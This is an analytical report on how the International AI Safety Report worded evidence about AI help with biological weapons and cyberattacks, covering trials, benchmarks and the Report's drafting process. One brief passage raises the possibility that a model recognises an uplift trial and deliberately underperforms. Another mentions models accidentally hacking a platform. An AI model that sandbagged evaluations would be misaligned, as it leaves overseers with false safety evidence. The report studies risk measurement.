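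Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction except on safety and on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The five tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

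| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A "typical" task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial's main result showed no statistically significant effect of AI, but this is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed beforehand had expected lower rates, 12% and 27%. The tasks were far harder than expected, and so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

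The check from the previous section is whether the interval excludes zero and whether it excludes a worrying threshold. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of −9 to +6, so the trial found no uplift and rules out the invented threshold of 10 points. But the same data are compatible with AI having multiplied the success rate by 2.6. When hardly anyone succeeds, even a large multiple adds few points, so a company that sets its threshold as a multiple and one that sets it in points could draw opposite conclusions from this trial.

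There were signs that AI gave modest help with individual tasks and steps. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than those without it, and a larger share of them reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate of 1.42 also suggests modest help, although Hong and colleagues devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

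Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. AI users placed their first orders for materials sooner, but their orders were no more likely to be correct.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and its participants had four hours' training in how to use them, so Hong and colleagues agree that the result does not estimate the worst case. According to a later analysis described by Chan and colleagues, people overstate the barrier of hands-on skill, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. That is worrying, but it concerns the accuracy of the models' answers, while the trial measured what novices did with the guidance.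 Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with the models of late 2026.

The trial also left out some of the barriers that matter most. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, though perhaps with more time and determination.

### Criticism of the developers' tests

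Early critics thought the null results were oversold. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected to RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, because RAND had only studied planning. Walsh suggested that OpenAI's conclusion might be an overstatement too, though OpenAI had partly answered this in advance by calling its finding inconclusive and a starting point for more research. A forum post was headed *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, although OpenAI had reported "at most a mild uplift".

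Gupta and colleagues make a different criticism of the developers, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on qualitative judgements in their early tests, without control groups, random assignment or thresholds set beforehand. This is wrong about the OpenAI study they cite, which had a control group and assigned people at random. Their stronger evidence is a review by McCaslin and colleagues, which found that no developer's report on a model met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a company that reports "substantial" help found a robust effect or a chance result from a few volunteers.

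Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos make the best defence of small studies. They argue that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that it makes little sense to pursue statistical significance, and that researchers should record in detail how AI helps or misleads people. Such records can reveal errors like the imaginary red buttons, but they are less useful for deciding whether a sentence about uplift is true.

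A newer worry is that a model may recognise an uplift trial and underperform in it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* offers this as one possible explanation for a dip in the results of Claude Opus 4.6. If this happens, a null result would be weaker evidence that the model provides no uplift.

### Which sentences match the measurements?

| The Report's wording | Nearest measurement | Match |
|---|---|---|
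| AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices" (January 2025) | Two planning studies with no significant effect; no test of novices with o1 | Goes beyond |
| Usefulness to novices "remains uncertain" (January 2025) | The same studies | Fits |
| AI "could soon assist users" to develop biological weapons (October 2025) | Anthropic's trial, which had already found help with proxy tasks | Falls short, if proxy tasks count |
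| AI matches or exceeds experts on many benchmarks (February 2026) | The virology test, among others | Fits |
| AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone" (February 2026) | One small trial of acquisition tasks, plus tests of models working alone | Goes beyond |
| Evidence of real-world uplift "is mixed" (February 2026) | Planning and laboratory studies that point in different directions | Fits |
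| Practical barriers still challenge novices, "some experts argue" (February 2026) | The 2026 laboratory trial | Falls short |

The claim about "substantially more" assistance is the most important of these for the biology question and the hardest to judge. Bengio and colleagues cite three works for it, including Anthropic's document on Opus 4 and the virology test, which had no group of novices using the internet. The phrase "controlled studies" therefore makes the evidence sound broader than it was. They did qualify the claim with "suggest" and ask for larger studies.

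Those studies have since come out, and they support only part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues' result strongly supports it for finding and using technical information, and also supports the February edition's more modest statement that AI gets novices to relevant information faster than searching does. Hong and colleagues' trial weakens the case for the word "substantially" in laboratory work, at least for the models of 2025. The evidence on planning is mixed, with a positive result from Anthropic's small trial and a negative one from Amazon's large trial. "Weapons development" covers all of this work, so the sentence is too broad for the evidence.

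The February edition was too cautious about the barriers novices face, attributing only to "some experts" the view that complex procedures still defeat them. Its writers could not have known this, because the measurement came two weeks later. In that study, 144 of 153 novices failed to complete the core tasks in a laboratory that someone else had paid for and stocked, and having AI made no detectable difference.

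## How did the wording on cyberattacks change, and what evidence moved it?

The International AI Safety Report stated much more firmly in February 2026 than in January 2025 that real attackers use AI and that AI can find flaws in software. Those findings alone don't answer the cyber effect question, which is whether AI makes real attacks faster, larger or more effective. The wording on that point changed less, and the February 2026 edition contains two sentences about it that are hard to reconcile. The answer to the autonomous attack question remained No throughout this period.

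"Box" and "text" mean the same as in the biology table, and "summary" means the executive summary. All the October quotations again come from the text.

| Claim | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by real attackers | "beginning to use general-purpose AI for offensive cyber operations" (box) | "state-linked and criminal groups are actively using AI models" | "strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI" (box) |
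| Effect on attacks | "growing but currently limited risks" (box) | test performance "is translating into real-world impacts" | effect on overall scale and severity "remains uncertain" (box); "contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" (text) |
| Technical skill | "low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks" (box) | can "compete with top human teams in hacking competitions" | "particularly good at discovering software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code" (box) |
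| Autonomy | "have not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions" (text) | "significant weaknesses" at full attacks "without human guidance" | "Fully autonomous end-to-end attacks, however, have not been reported" (box) |
| Attack or defence | "remains unclear" (box) | "currently unclear" | "remains uncertain" (summary) |

### Who uses AI, and for what

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report described state-sponsored groups as "actively exploring" AI to survey their targets. The October update described both these groups and criminals as "actively using" it. The February 2026 report called the evidence of use by both "strong".

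The listed uses hardly changed. The January and October lists both include translating technical documents, studying publicly known flaws, avoiding detection, and writing code, and the February list is a shorter version. The firmer wording mainly reflects more reports from more companies, plus one from Europol, the EU's police agency, on the rise of malicious language models. Attackers may well have been using AI more in these ways too.

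In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues also wrote that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware that "lower the skill threshold for conducting attacks".

Most of the references for these claims carry an asterisk, which marks work by an AI company. A developer can spot and report misuse because it can read what suspicious users type, but it sees only its own customers. Attackers can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it offline, where no company can monitor them. Developers' reports therefore probably undercount attackers' use of AI, by an unknown amount.

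### Why evidence of use is seldom evidence of effect

The strongest claim about effects came in October, when Bengio wrote that performance in tests was "translating into real-world impacts". The sentences after it describe who uses AI and for which tasks, but give no figures for attacks becoming faster, cheaper or more successful, so "impacts" may mean only that the skills were being used outside tests. The same Key Update's line about AI "uplifting" biological threats also covers cyber threats, again without a measurement.

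All but one of the other claims about effects in the October passage are forecasts, which do not count for the cyber effect question. Bengio cited a prediction by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly (defined as 95–100% confidence) make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027. The exception is Bengio's claim that defenders now sometimes have only days to deal with a flaw after it becomes public. He presented this as a result of AI's skill at finding and patching flaws, but the evidence before it consists of tests and competitions, which cannot show why real attackers have sped up.

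In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the box that it was uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because causes are difficult to establish. A few pages later, in the section text, they wrote that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale", and that its exact effect on frequency was unknown. The two statements conflict, or nearly conflict, on scale, but the box doesn't mention speed. Speed alone would be enough for the cyber effect question, so a resolver who accepts the section text has grounds for Yes.

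It is less clear whether the evidence supports that sentence. Much of it comes from threat reports, in which security firms, AI developers and government agencies describe attacks. These reports can show that an attacker used a model, but showing that the model made a difference would require knowing what the same attacker would have managed without it. In the biology trials, the internet-only group provided that comparison, but researchers cannot randomly assign real attackers to work without AI.

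Trends in the number of attacks don't solve the problem, because defenders count only the attacks they notice:

$$\text{growth in recorded attacks} = \text{growth in real attacks} \times \text{growth in the share detected}$$

Bengio and colleagues quote a 32% rise in identity-based attacks for the first half of 2025, but better detection could account for part of a rise that size. Suppose recorded attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,320 while defenders go from noticing 50% of attacks to noticing 60% (these detection rates are invented). The actual number of attacks has then risen from 2,000 to 2,200, an increase of 10% rather than 32% (1.32 = 1.10 × 1.20). AI might explain only part of that 10%, since crime could also have grown for other reasons.

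A table in the February edition tries to separate these causes by type of threat, and its assessments are more cautious than the sentence about speed and scale. For stolen data and passwords, Bengio and colleagues cite a 92.7% increase in the volume of data taken by ten major ransomware families. But they judge AI's contribution to be limited and "likely secondary to other factors", though they add that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without it. They judge that AI also appears to have contributed to the development of attack tools, but was again probably secondary.

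They are most confident about phishing and deepfakes, where they think AI very likely contributed to the increase. But they say phishing is outside the cyber section's scope and appears in the table only for comparison. A resolver who counts phishing as a cyberattack can therefore justify a Yes much more easily than one who follows the section's definition.

Government agencies have since used less cautious wording. In June 2026 the security agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand said that AI "increases the speed and complexity of attacks", according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). That statement would resolve the cyber effect question if the question named those agencies as its source.

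### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-known number in the Report's cyber passages, 77%, comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 2023 and 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and competing teams built systems that had to find and repair them without human help.

DARPA (2024) reported that the teams' systems found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15 at the semifinal in August 2024. A year later, the systems of seven finalists found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 86%. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

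The Report's lower figure comes from the first announcement. Cybersecurity Dive gave the original total as 70 planted flaws, so the 54 found were 77% of the total and the 43 patched were 61%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 in an undated note, so the correction may have come too late for the Report.

The more serious mistake is that the Report credits the 77% to a single system, when DARPA's count combines the flaws found by all seven finalists. Bengio credited "one AI system" in October, and Bengio and colleagues did the same in February. The February box also says this agent ranked among more than 400 mostly human teams, but DARPA's contest had only 42 entrants.

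Even the corrected figure is an awkward measure of how much AI could help an attacker. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the organisers' database and the teams' code. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The systems could read the source code of the programs they examined, and the scoring favoured defence, with up to six points for a repair and two for proving that a flaw existed.

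The study also shows that the team with the second-highest score for proving flaws, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied mainly on conventional automated testing and used language models for supporting tasks. The final ranking did not measure hacking skill very well. The winning system scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues found that stability accounted for most of the gap. Several systems stalled or crashed partway through the 143 hours. The competition is good evidence that automated systems containing language models can find flaws cheaply in code they can read, but weaker evidence about what a criminal with a chatbot can do to a company's network.

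The January edition also contains a figure that could be confused with October's 77%. It reports that OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of vulnerabilities on the AI Cyber Challenge, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. All the systems in the 2024 semifinal found only 37% between them, so the 79% must come from a separate test, probably one by Ristea and colleagues that the edition cites. Comparing the January and October figures could therefore wrongly suggest that AI had got slightly worse.

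### Capture-the-flag contests

Capture-the-flag contests are closer to hacking than searching source code for flaws is. Entrants solve security puzzles, often by breaking into a deliberately weak system to retrieve hidden data. Cybench is a benchmark of professional-level puzzles. In the January edition, Bengio reported that the best score on it rose from 10% for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. Without hints, the models solved no puzzle that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. On OpenAI's high-school-level puzzles, the best score rose from 20% to 43%.

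These scores fit January's phrase "low- and medium-complexity" tasks well. In February, Bengio and colleagues charted further improvement on Cybench and three other benchmarks. They also reported that one AI system finished in the top 3% at picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional contest, which shows how much results depend on the choice of contest.

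The two results are compatible because a percentile depends on who else entered. A system can finish in the "top 3%" without performing like an expert, and this one failed completely on the puzzles that professionals set each other. The box's statement that AI systems "now score highly in cybersecurity competitions" is therefore accurate only for some competitions, a qualification that appears in the section text.

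Bengio and colleagues gave reasons why test scores could overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. Scores could be too high because skill at analysing source code does not transfer reliably to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. They could be too low because testers may not try hard enough to draw out what a model can do. Outsiders have reportedly used scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work, to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown.

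Discoveries in working software avoid some of these problems. In the January edition, Bengio described how Google's Big Sleep system helped find an unknown exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for its maintainers to fix it. The February edition describes another Big Sleep discovery, a critical flaw in a database engine. Memorised answers can't explain these results, but they come from researchers at a well-funded company who were working to help defenders.

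The contrast between picoCTF and PlaidCTF dates from 2025, and testers have since had to look for harder material. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the industry was redesigning its tests by July 2026. Irregular, a lab that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, had by then released a benchmark in which models must reach a restricted network.

### How much of an attack can AI carry out alone?

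All three publications describe AI as unable to carry out a whole attack alone, but their exact claims differ. In January, Bengio wrote that "published systems" had not broken into real networks autonomously. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack. An AI system that broke into a network by itself but needed a human to finish the attack would contradict the January claim but not the February one.

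The explanation for what limited AI systems also changed. In January 2025, Bengio stressed that hacking is exacting work, because a hacker has to explore an unfamiliar system and change plans along the way, and a single wrong character can ruin the attempt. By February 2026, AI systems had probed networks for weaknesses without help in laboratory experiments. Bengio and colleagues now attributed the limit to the length of a full attack, during which the systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors.

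The most important single piece of evidence on autonomy came in November 2025, between the October and February reports. An AI developer (Anthropic, although the February report doesn't name it) reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decision points. The February report describes this as "semi-autonomous" and includes it in the box.

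The percentage is less precise than it looks. Bengio and colleagues cite only the developer for it, and "effort" could mean hours of work, steps completed or commands sent. The developer could read the attacker's exchanges with its models but presumably could not see what the attacker's staff did elsewhere, so it would have had to estimate the human share.

The difference between 80% and 90% also matters more than it seems. If "effort" means human working time, and the automated part $a$ needs no supervision, then the number of attacks that a team can run in the time it once needed for one is

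$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

At 80% automation that is five attacks, and at 90% it is ten. Small errors in the estimate therefore greatly change how worried a defender should be, and increasingly so as $a$ approaches 100%. But if the humans' decisions are the slow or difficult part, the real gain could be much smaller than either figure.

None of this changes the answer to the autonomous attack question. Humans were involved at the intrusion's critical points, so it was not autonomous from end to end, whether AI did 80%, 90% or 99% of the work. But a question about a "mostly" automated attack would have resolved Yes in February, based on one company's account.

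In the February box, Bengio and colleagues made two claims about autonomous attacks that need different evidence. They wrote that AI systems "cannot yet" execute such attacks and that the attacks "have not been reported". The laboratory failures support the first claim, at least for the systems researchers had tested. The absence of public reports is weaker evidence about what AI systems can do, since a successful attacker has no reason to disclose how little the humans did.

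The situation was already changing when the edition came out. The edition drew on evidence published before December 2025. In the middle of that month, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) reported that fully AI-run attacks now looked unavoidable. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that by July 2026, OpenAI models had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

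### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The conclusion on this point hardly changed in a year, apart from the swap of "unclear" for "uncertain". The reasoning behind it did develop.

In the January edition, Bengio thought AI was likely to shift the balance towards attackers only if it automated tasks that attackers need but not the matching defensive tasks, or if attackers had access to the best AI and some defenders did not. He gave hospitals as an example of defenders that might fall behind, because they have small security budgets and old, mismatched networks. He also warned that defenders might use AI to find flaws in code already in use and still need weeks to fix them. Heartbleed, for example, left systems exposed long after a patch was available.

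In October, Bengio set out an argument for each side. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and patch them all. But an attacker usually has to take several steps, and each is a chance to get caught. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose an attack has six stages, and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one. The attacker gets through unnoticed about a quarter of the time:

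$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

Now suppose that AI makes attempts so cheap that the attacker tries ten similar organisations instead of one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.95$$

In this example, AI does not make any single attempt more likely to succeed, but at least one attempt almost always does. If defenders use AI to raise their chance of detecting each stage to 40%, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5% per attempt, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to 38%. The balance between attackers and defenders depends on whether attacks get cheaper faster than detection improves, and none of the three publications measures either rate.

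In February, Bengio and colleagues put more weight on future choices about access to models, research funding and standards. They pointed out that no standard method exists for checking the quality of AI security products, and that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools. Attackers can use any tool that works, even if it is unreliable. In defenders' favor, they noted that AI companies had announced agents to find and repair flaws, and that researchers had suggested using AI to rewrite large bodies of code to make them safer.

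One way to avoid the answer "uncertain" is to give different answers for different periods. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), a news release from the US National Academies, describes higher risk in the near term and possibly stronger security in the long run, given investment and coordination. The January edition already contained much of this idea. Bengio expected a "critical transition period" in which attackers could exploit old code faster than defenders could patch it. The later publications do not develop the idea. If a forecasting question about the balance between attackers and defenders gives no time horizon, the answer is likely to remain "unclear" in future editions of the Report.

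### Why the cyber wording became firmer than the biology wording

On biology, the February 2026 box reports that developers could not rule out that AI could help novices. On cyberattacks, it states that attackers use AI and cites a real intrusion. This difference reflects the evidence available in each field more than the relative size of the dangers.

Cyberattacks are common and leave traces. Victims notice missing data, security firms examine the malware, and AI companies keep records of what their users asked for. To show that criminals use AI, Bengio and colleagues could cite several organisations that had observed different attackers. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare and much of the evidence is secret, so a year without a public report of AI-assisted weapons work is weak evidence that none took place.

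Researchers can also test hacking itself, lawfully and on a large scale. They can copy a real program, plant a flaw in it and let an AI system attack the copy without harming anyone. The result is usually clear, because they can check whether a proposed attack makes the program misbehave. Biologists have to rely on proxy tasks and graded plans. The AI Cyber Challenge could score dozens of flaws in under a week, whereas the large laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks.

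This advantage applies to evidence about use and skill, but mostly not to evidence about effect. Biology has randomised trials. The cyber sections describe no equivalent, although in January 2025 Bengio had listed research on humans and AI attacking together as a main gap in the evidence. Such a trial would be legal and fairly cheap. Novices would try to break into a practice network, half of them using a model, and researchers would count how many in each group succeeded. This would measure how much the model adds, which can't be measured from threat reports, though it wouldn't show how much AI had increased real crime.

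## How is the wording drafted, and is it a consensus?

Just over 30 people wrote the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio, as Chair, had the final say on its content. No government approved the text. The edition is a consensus only in a loose sense. One team described where researchers agree and disagree, and many other experts read drafts and tried to correct them.

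### From first draft to final text

Bengio and colleagues describe the process for the second edition roughly as follows.

1. Section writers produce drafts, working under three chapter leads and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl.
2. Outside specialists read the early drafts on their own subjects.
3. The team combines the sections into a consolidated draft.
4. Three groups review that draft: the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international bodies nominate; the Senior Advisers, who are prominent researchers of the Chair's choosing; and a number of companies and civil society organisations.
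5. The writers and the Chair go through the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate".

Government nominees on the panel can point out mistakes or argue for softer wording, but they can't remove a sentence. According to the edition's list of contributors, the panel gave "technical feedback only", while the writing team had "full discretion" over the content. The January 2025 writing team had the same discretion, and in his foreword Bengio thanked the UK government for agreeing to its complete independence.

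The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the formal rules, which date from February 2024. The Chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording. The panel should meet at least twice. If its members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

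Neither edition's contents page lists an appendix of objections, and the February biology section has no dissenting footnote. This doesn't show that the whole panel agreed with the wording on uplift. The UK wrote these rules for the Interim Report and the January 2025 edition and meant to review them before any later one, so the option to record an objection may have changed by 2026. An official who finds one verb slightly too strong also has little reason to put a country's name to a footnote about it.

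The UK also provides most of the administrative staff. Nine of the 14 people in the February edition's secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other five work at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The secretariat compiles the panel's comments and coordinates the edits, so civil servants see the disputes but have no vote on them. In The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), Clare said that the secretariat only handles delivery and that Mila, not the government, contracts the writers.

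In that interview, Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, also said that the writers had no obligation to accept comments from companies or governments. He was less clear about comments from the Chair and the formal advisers, some of which the writers apparently did have to accept. He recalled that a "very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph in the first chapter and failed to get the writers to change it. That chapter covers capabilities, so the dispute was not over the biology or cyber sections. Such accounts are rare, and this is a single anecdote from a writer with an interest in looking independent, but it fits the written rules.

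The procedures do not require the team to publish drafts or reviewers' comments, and it does not appear to have published any. Outsiders therefore can't check who first proposed the line about what developers could not exclude, or whether an earlier version was blunter.

### Reviewers with a stake in the text

Some companies reviewed text about themselves. The February biology box describes the precautions of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and all three are on that edition's list of industry reviewers. OpenAI is not on the January 2025 list, although its tests of o1 were that edition's main evidence on biological weapons. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company on the January list, is not on the February one.

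Some of the people who worked on the report also did research that it covers. RAND, which ran one of the two early planning studies that found no significant effect, reviewed both editions. The informal reviewers in 2026 included Jasper Götting, Seth Donoughe and Dan Hendrycks, who all worked on the Virology Capabilities Test. Judging by a remark of Clare's, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute seems to have led the work on the cyber section, and he co-wrote one of the four hacking benchmarks charted there.

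This is hard to avoid in a small field, and it has advantages, since the people who ran a test are the most likely to notice when someone misdescribes it. The mistaken claim that a single AI system found 77% of the flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge got through the review. DARPA, which ran the contest and would surely have caught the error, isn't on any of the reviewer lists.

Company review might still have affected the wording on uplift. The February wording suits the companies well. A developer that has just announced expensive safeguards would presumably rather read that it "could not exclude" a danger than that its product helps novices make weapons or that its concerns were unfounded. But the companies had already published almost the same words, so the writers could have copied them without any lobbying.

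### New writers and a narrower scope

Daniel Privitera, the first edition's lead writer, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, moved to advisory roles for the second edition, and Clare and Prunkl took over. Of the 28 members of the first writing group, 13 wrote for the second edition. Neither edition lists who drafted which section, so we can't tell whether the same person wrote about biological weapons both times. Some differences in wording may be due only to a change of writer.

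The narrower scope made malicious use more prominent in the report, but had less effect on the wording of individual sentences. The January 2025 edition had 13 sections on individual risks, four of them on malicious use. The February edition has eight, and half of them cover those same four subjects. Bengio said the scope was narrowed because rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and because other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel, cover the rest. That panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Someone who compared only the two contents pages could reasonably think that concern about attackers had grown, when the report had mostly dropped other subjects.

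### The United States leaves the list

The first edition's panel included an American official, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. On 4 July 2025 Bengio's panel still had an American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. The February 2026 list has no American but still includes all 29 other countries from the first edition.

Bengio confirmed to a journalist in February that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. The US also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so its reasons for declining may have had nothing to do with the text. The published procedures include no signature, so "declined to sign" presumably means that the government did not want its name on the list.

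The US absence probably had little effect on the wording. American officials had already commented on drafts, the leading American AI companies took part in the review, and several of the writers work at American universities. The absence matters more for claims about support. February's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate only if the organisations are included. On his website, Bengio and colleagues count 29 nations, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD.

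### What did governments and experts agree to?

Publicity for the Report makes government support sound firmer than it is. A press release carried by AAP describes the second edition as "backed by" its advisory panel. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece on the October Key Update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl claimed the "backing of 30 countries". The UK government wrote that the panel had "overseen" the Interim Report, although its own procedures give that job to the Chair.

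Governments nominated people to the panel, and some of those people were not officials. The first panel included several university professors and a Sony executive. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) as a conduit to his country's AI experts. A forecasting question that calls the Report "endorsed by 30 governments" is wrong, because no such endorsement took place.

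The experts did not promise to agree with every sentence either. In January 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition describes "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings, but its introduction commits the contributors only to the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary, a belief almost anyone could accept. Gregory Allen, the podcast's host, suggested that the Report was the closest thing on Earth to a scientific consensus about AI, and Clare agreed. They may be right, but mainly because nobody else has attempted anything as broad.

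### How the climate panel does it

Bengio modelled the Report partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, which he named as the inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Both review existing research and consult governments, but they differ greatly in the final stage of the process.

IPCC reports go through three rounds of review, the first by experts, the second by experts and governments, and the third by governments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They do this by consensus, according to Mach, Freeman and colleagues' *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), so a determined delegation can hold up a sentence. Governments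 accept the long chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through each line, though authors may afterwards change the chapters where needed to keep them consistent with the summary, according to the IPCC (2024). Wording that diplomats agree on for the summary can therefore end up in the science chapters.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference a veto makes. Suppose that each of 195 governments has a 1% chance of objecting to a strongly worded sentence, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody objects is

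$$0.99^{195} \approx 0.14$$

About six in seven such sentences would need negotiation. The chance that none of the AI panel's 32 nominees objects to a sentence is about 72%. If someone does object, the Chair can still keep the sentence.

De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, argue that approval makes states active participants and gives them ownership of what the summary contains. A government that has negotiated a sentence finds it harder to dismiss that sentence as foreign propaganda. But states can also use the negotiations to weaken the text. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the IPCC's 2023 summary. Outsiders know about this because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin had a reporter in the room, but no equivalent reporter covers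 the AI panel's meetings.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate option for the UN's AI panel, in which an advisory council could revise the wording if two thirds of its members approved each amendment. Weakening a sentence would then take a large bloc of countries rather than one. The International AI Safety Report has no such procedure, so a resolver can't claim that government negotiation makes its summary more authoritative.

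### Do expert bodies play down risk?

Some researchers think that scientists understate danger even without pressure from diplomats. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, called this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it comes from scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. Their evidence includes studies in which the IPCC's assessments of physical science had under-predicted at least some key features of warming. If these norms are the cause, keeping governments away from the text, as Bengio does, would not stop the understatement.

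One of Brysse's co-authors listed more examples in Scientific American. A 2007 comparison with observations found that projections were accurate for carbon dioxide but too low for temperature and sea level. A 2008 analysis found that the sea had risen faster than two of three earlier IPCC reports had forecast. A 2009 review of hundreds of papers found several areas where scientists had predicted too little and none where they had predicted too much.

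Pressure to speak with one voice may add to this. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* cites the West Antarctic ice sheet. Nearly all the experts on an IPCC assessment agreed that warming might make the ice sheet disintegrate, but some thought this was a distant prospect and others thought it might be much closer. A group that fears looking divided has trouble reporting such a disagreement, because readers might dismiss it all as opinion.

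Skeptical Science's *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama*, a blog post that mostly accepts the theory, describes the IPCC's temperature projections as exceptionally accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the 2007 comparison. According to both, the sea-level projections were too low, so the bias, if it is one, seems to vary with the subject.

The test is harder to apply to the International AI Safety Report, because a phrase like "could meaningfully assist novices" contains no number to check against a measurement. A rough version is still possible using the seven biology statements compared earlier with the nearest measurements, four of which did not match. If the Report erred on the side of least drama, those four should have made the danger look smaller. Only October's "could soon assist users" did. The other three made AI look more helpful to attackers, or the barriers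 to novices weaker, than the measurements did.

So three of the four misses were on the alarming side. If each direction were equally likely, at least three of four would fall on that side by chance 5 times in 16, which is far too often for the result to show a bias. But the result also doesn't support the idea that the Report routinely plays down biological risk.

### Did the search for agreement shape the wording on uplift?

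Thin evidence explains most of the Report's hedging. Another possible explanation is that reviewers weakened what the writers would otherwise have said. Drafts would show which is right, but even without them, readers can compare the Report with what its writers wrote or said on their own.

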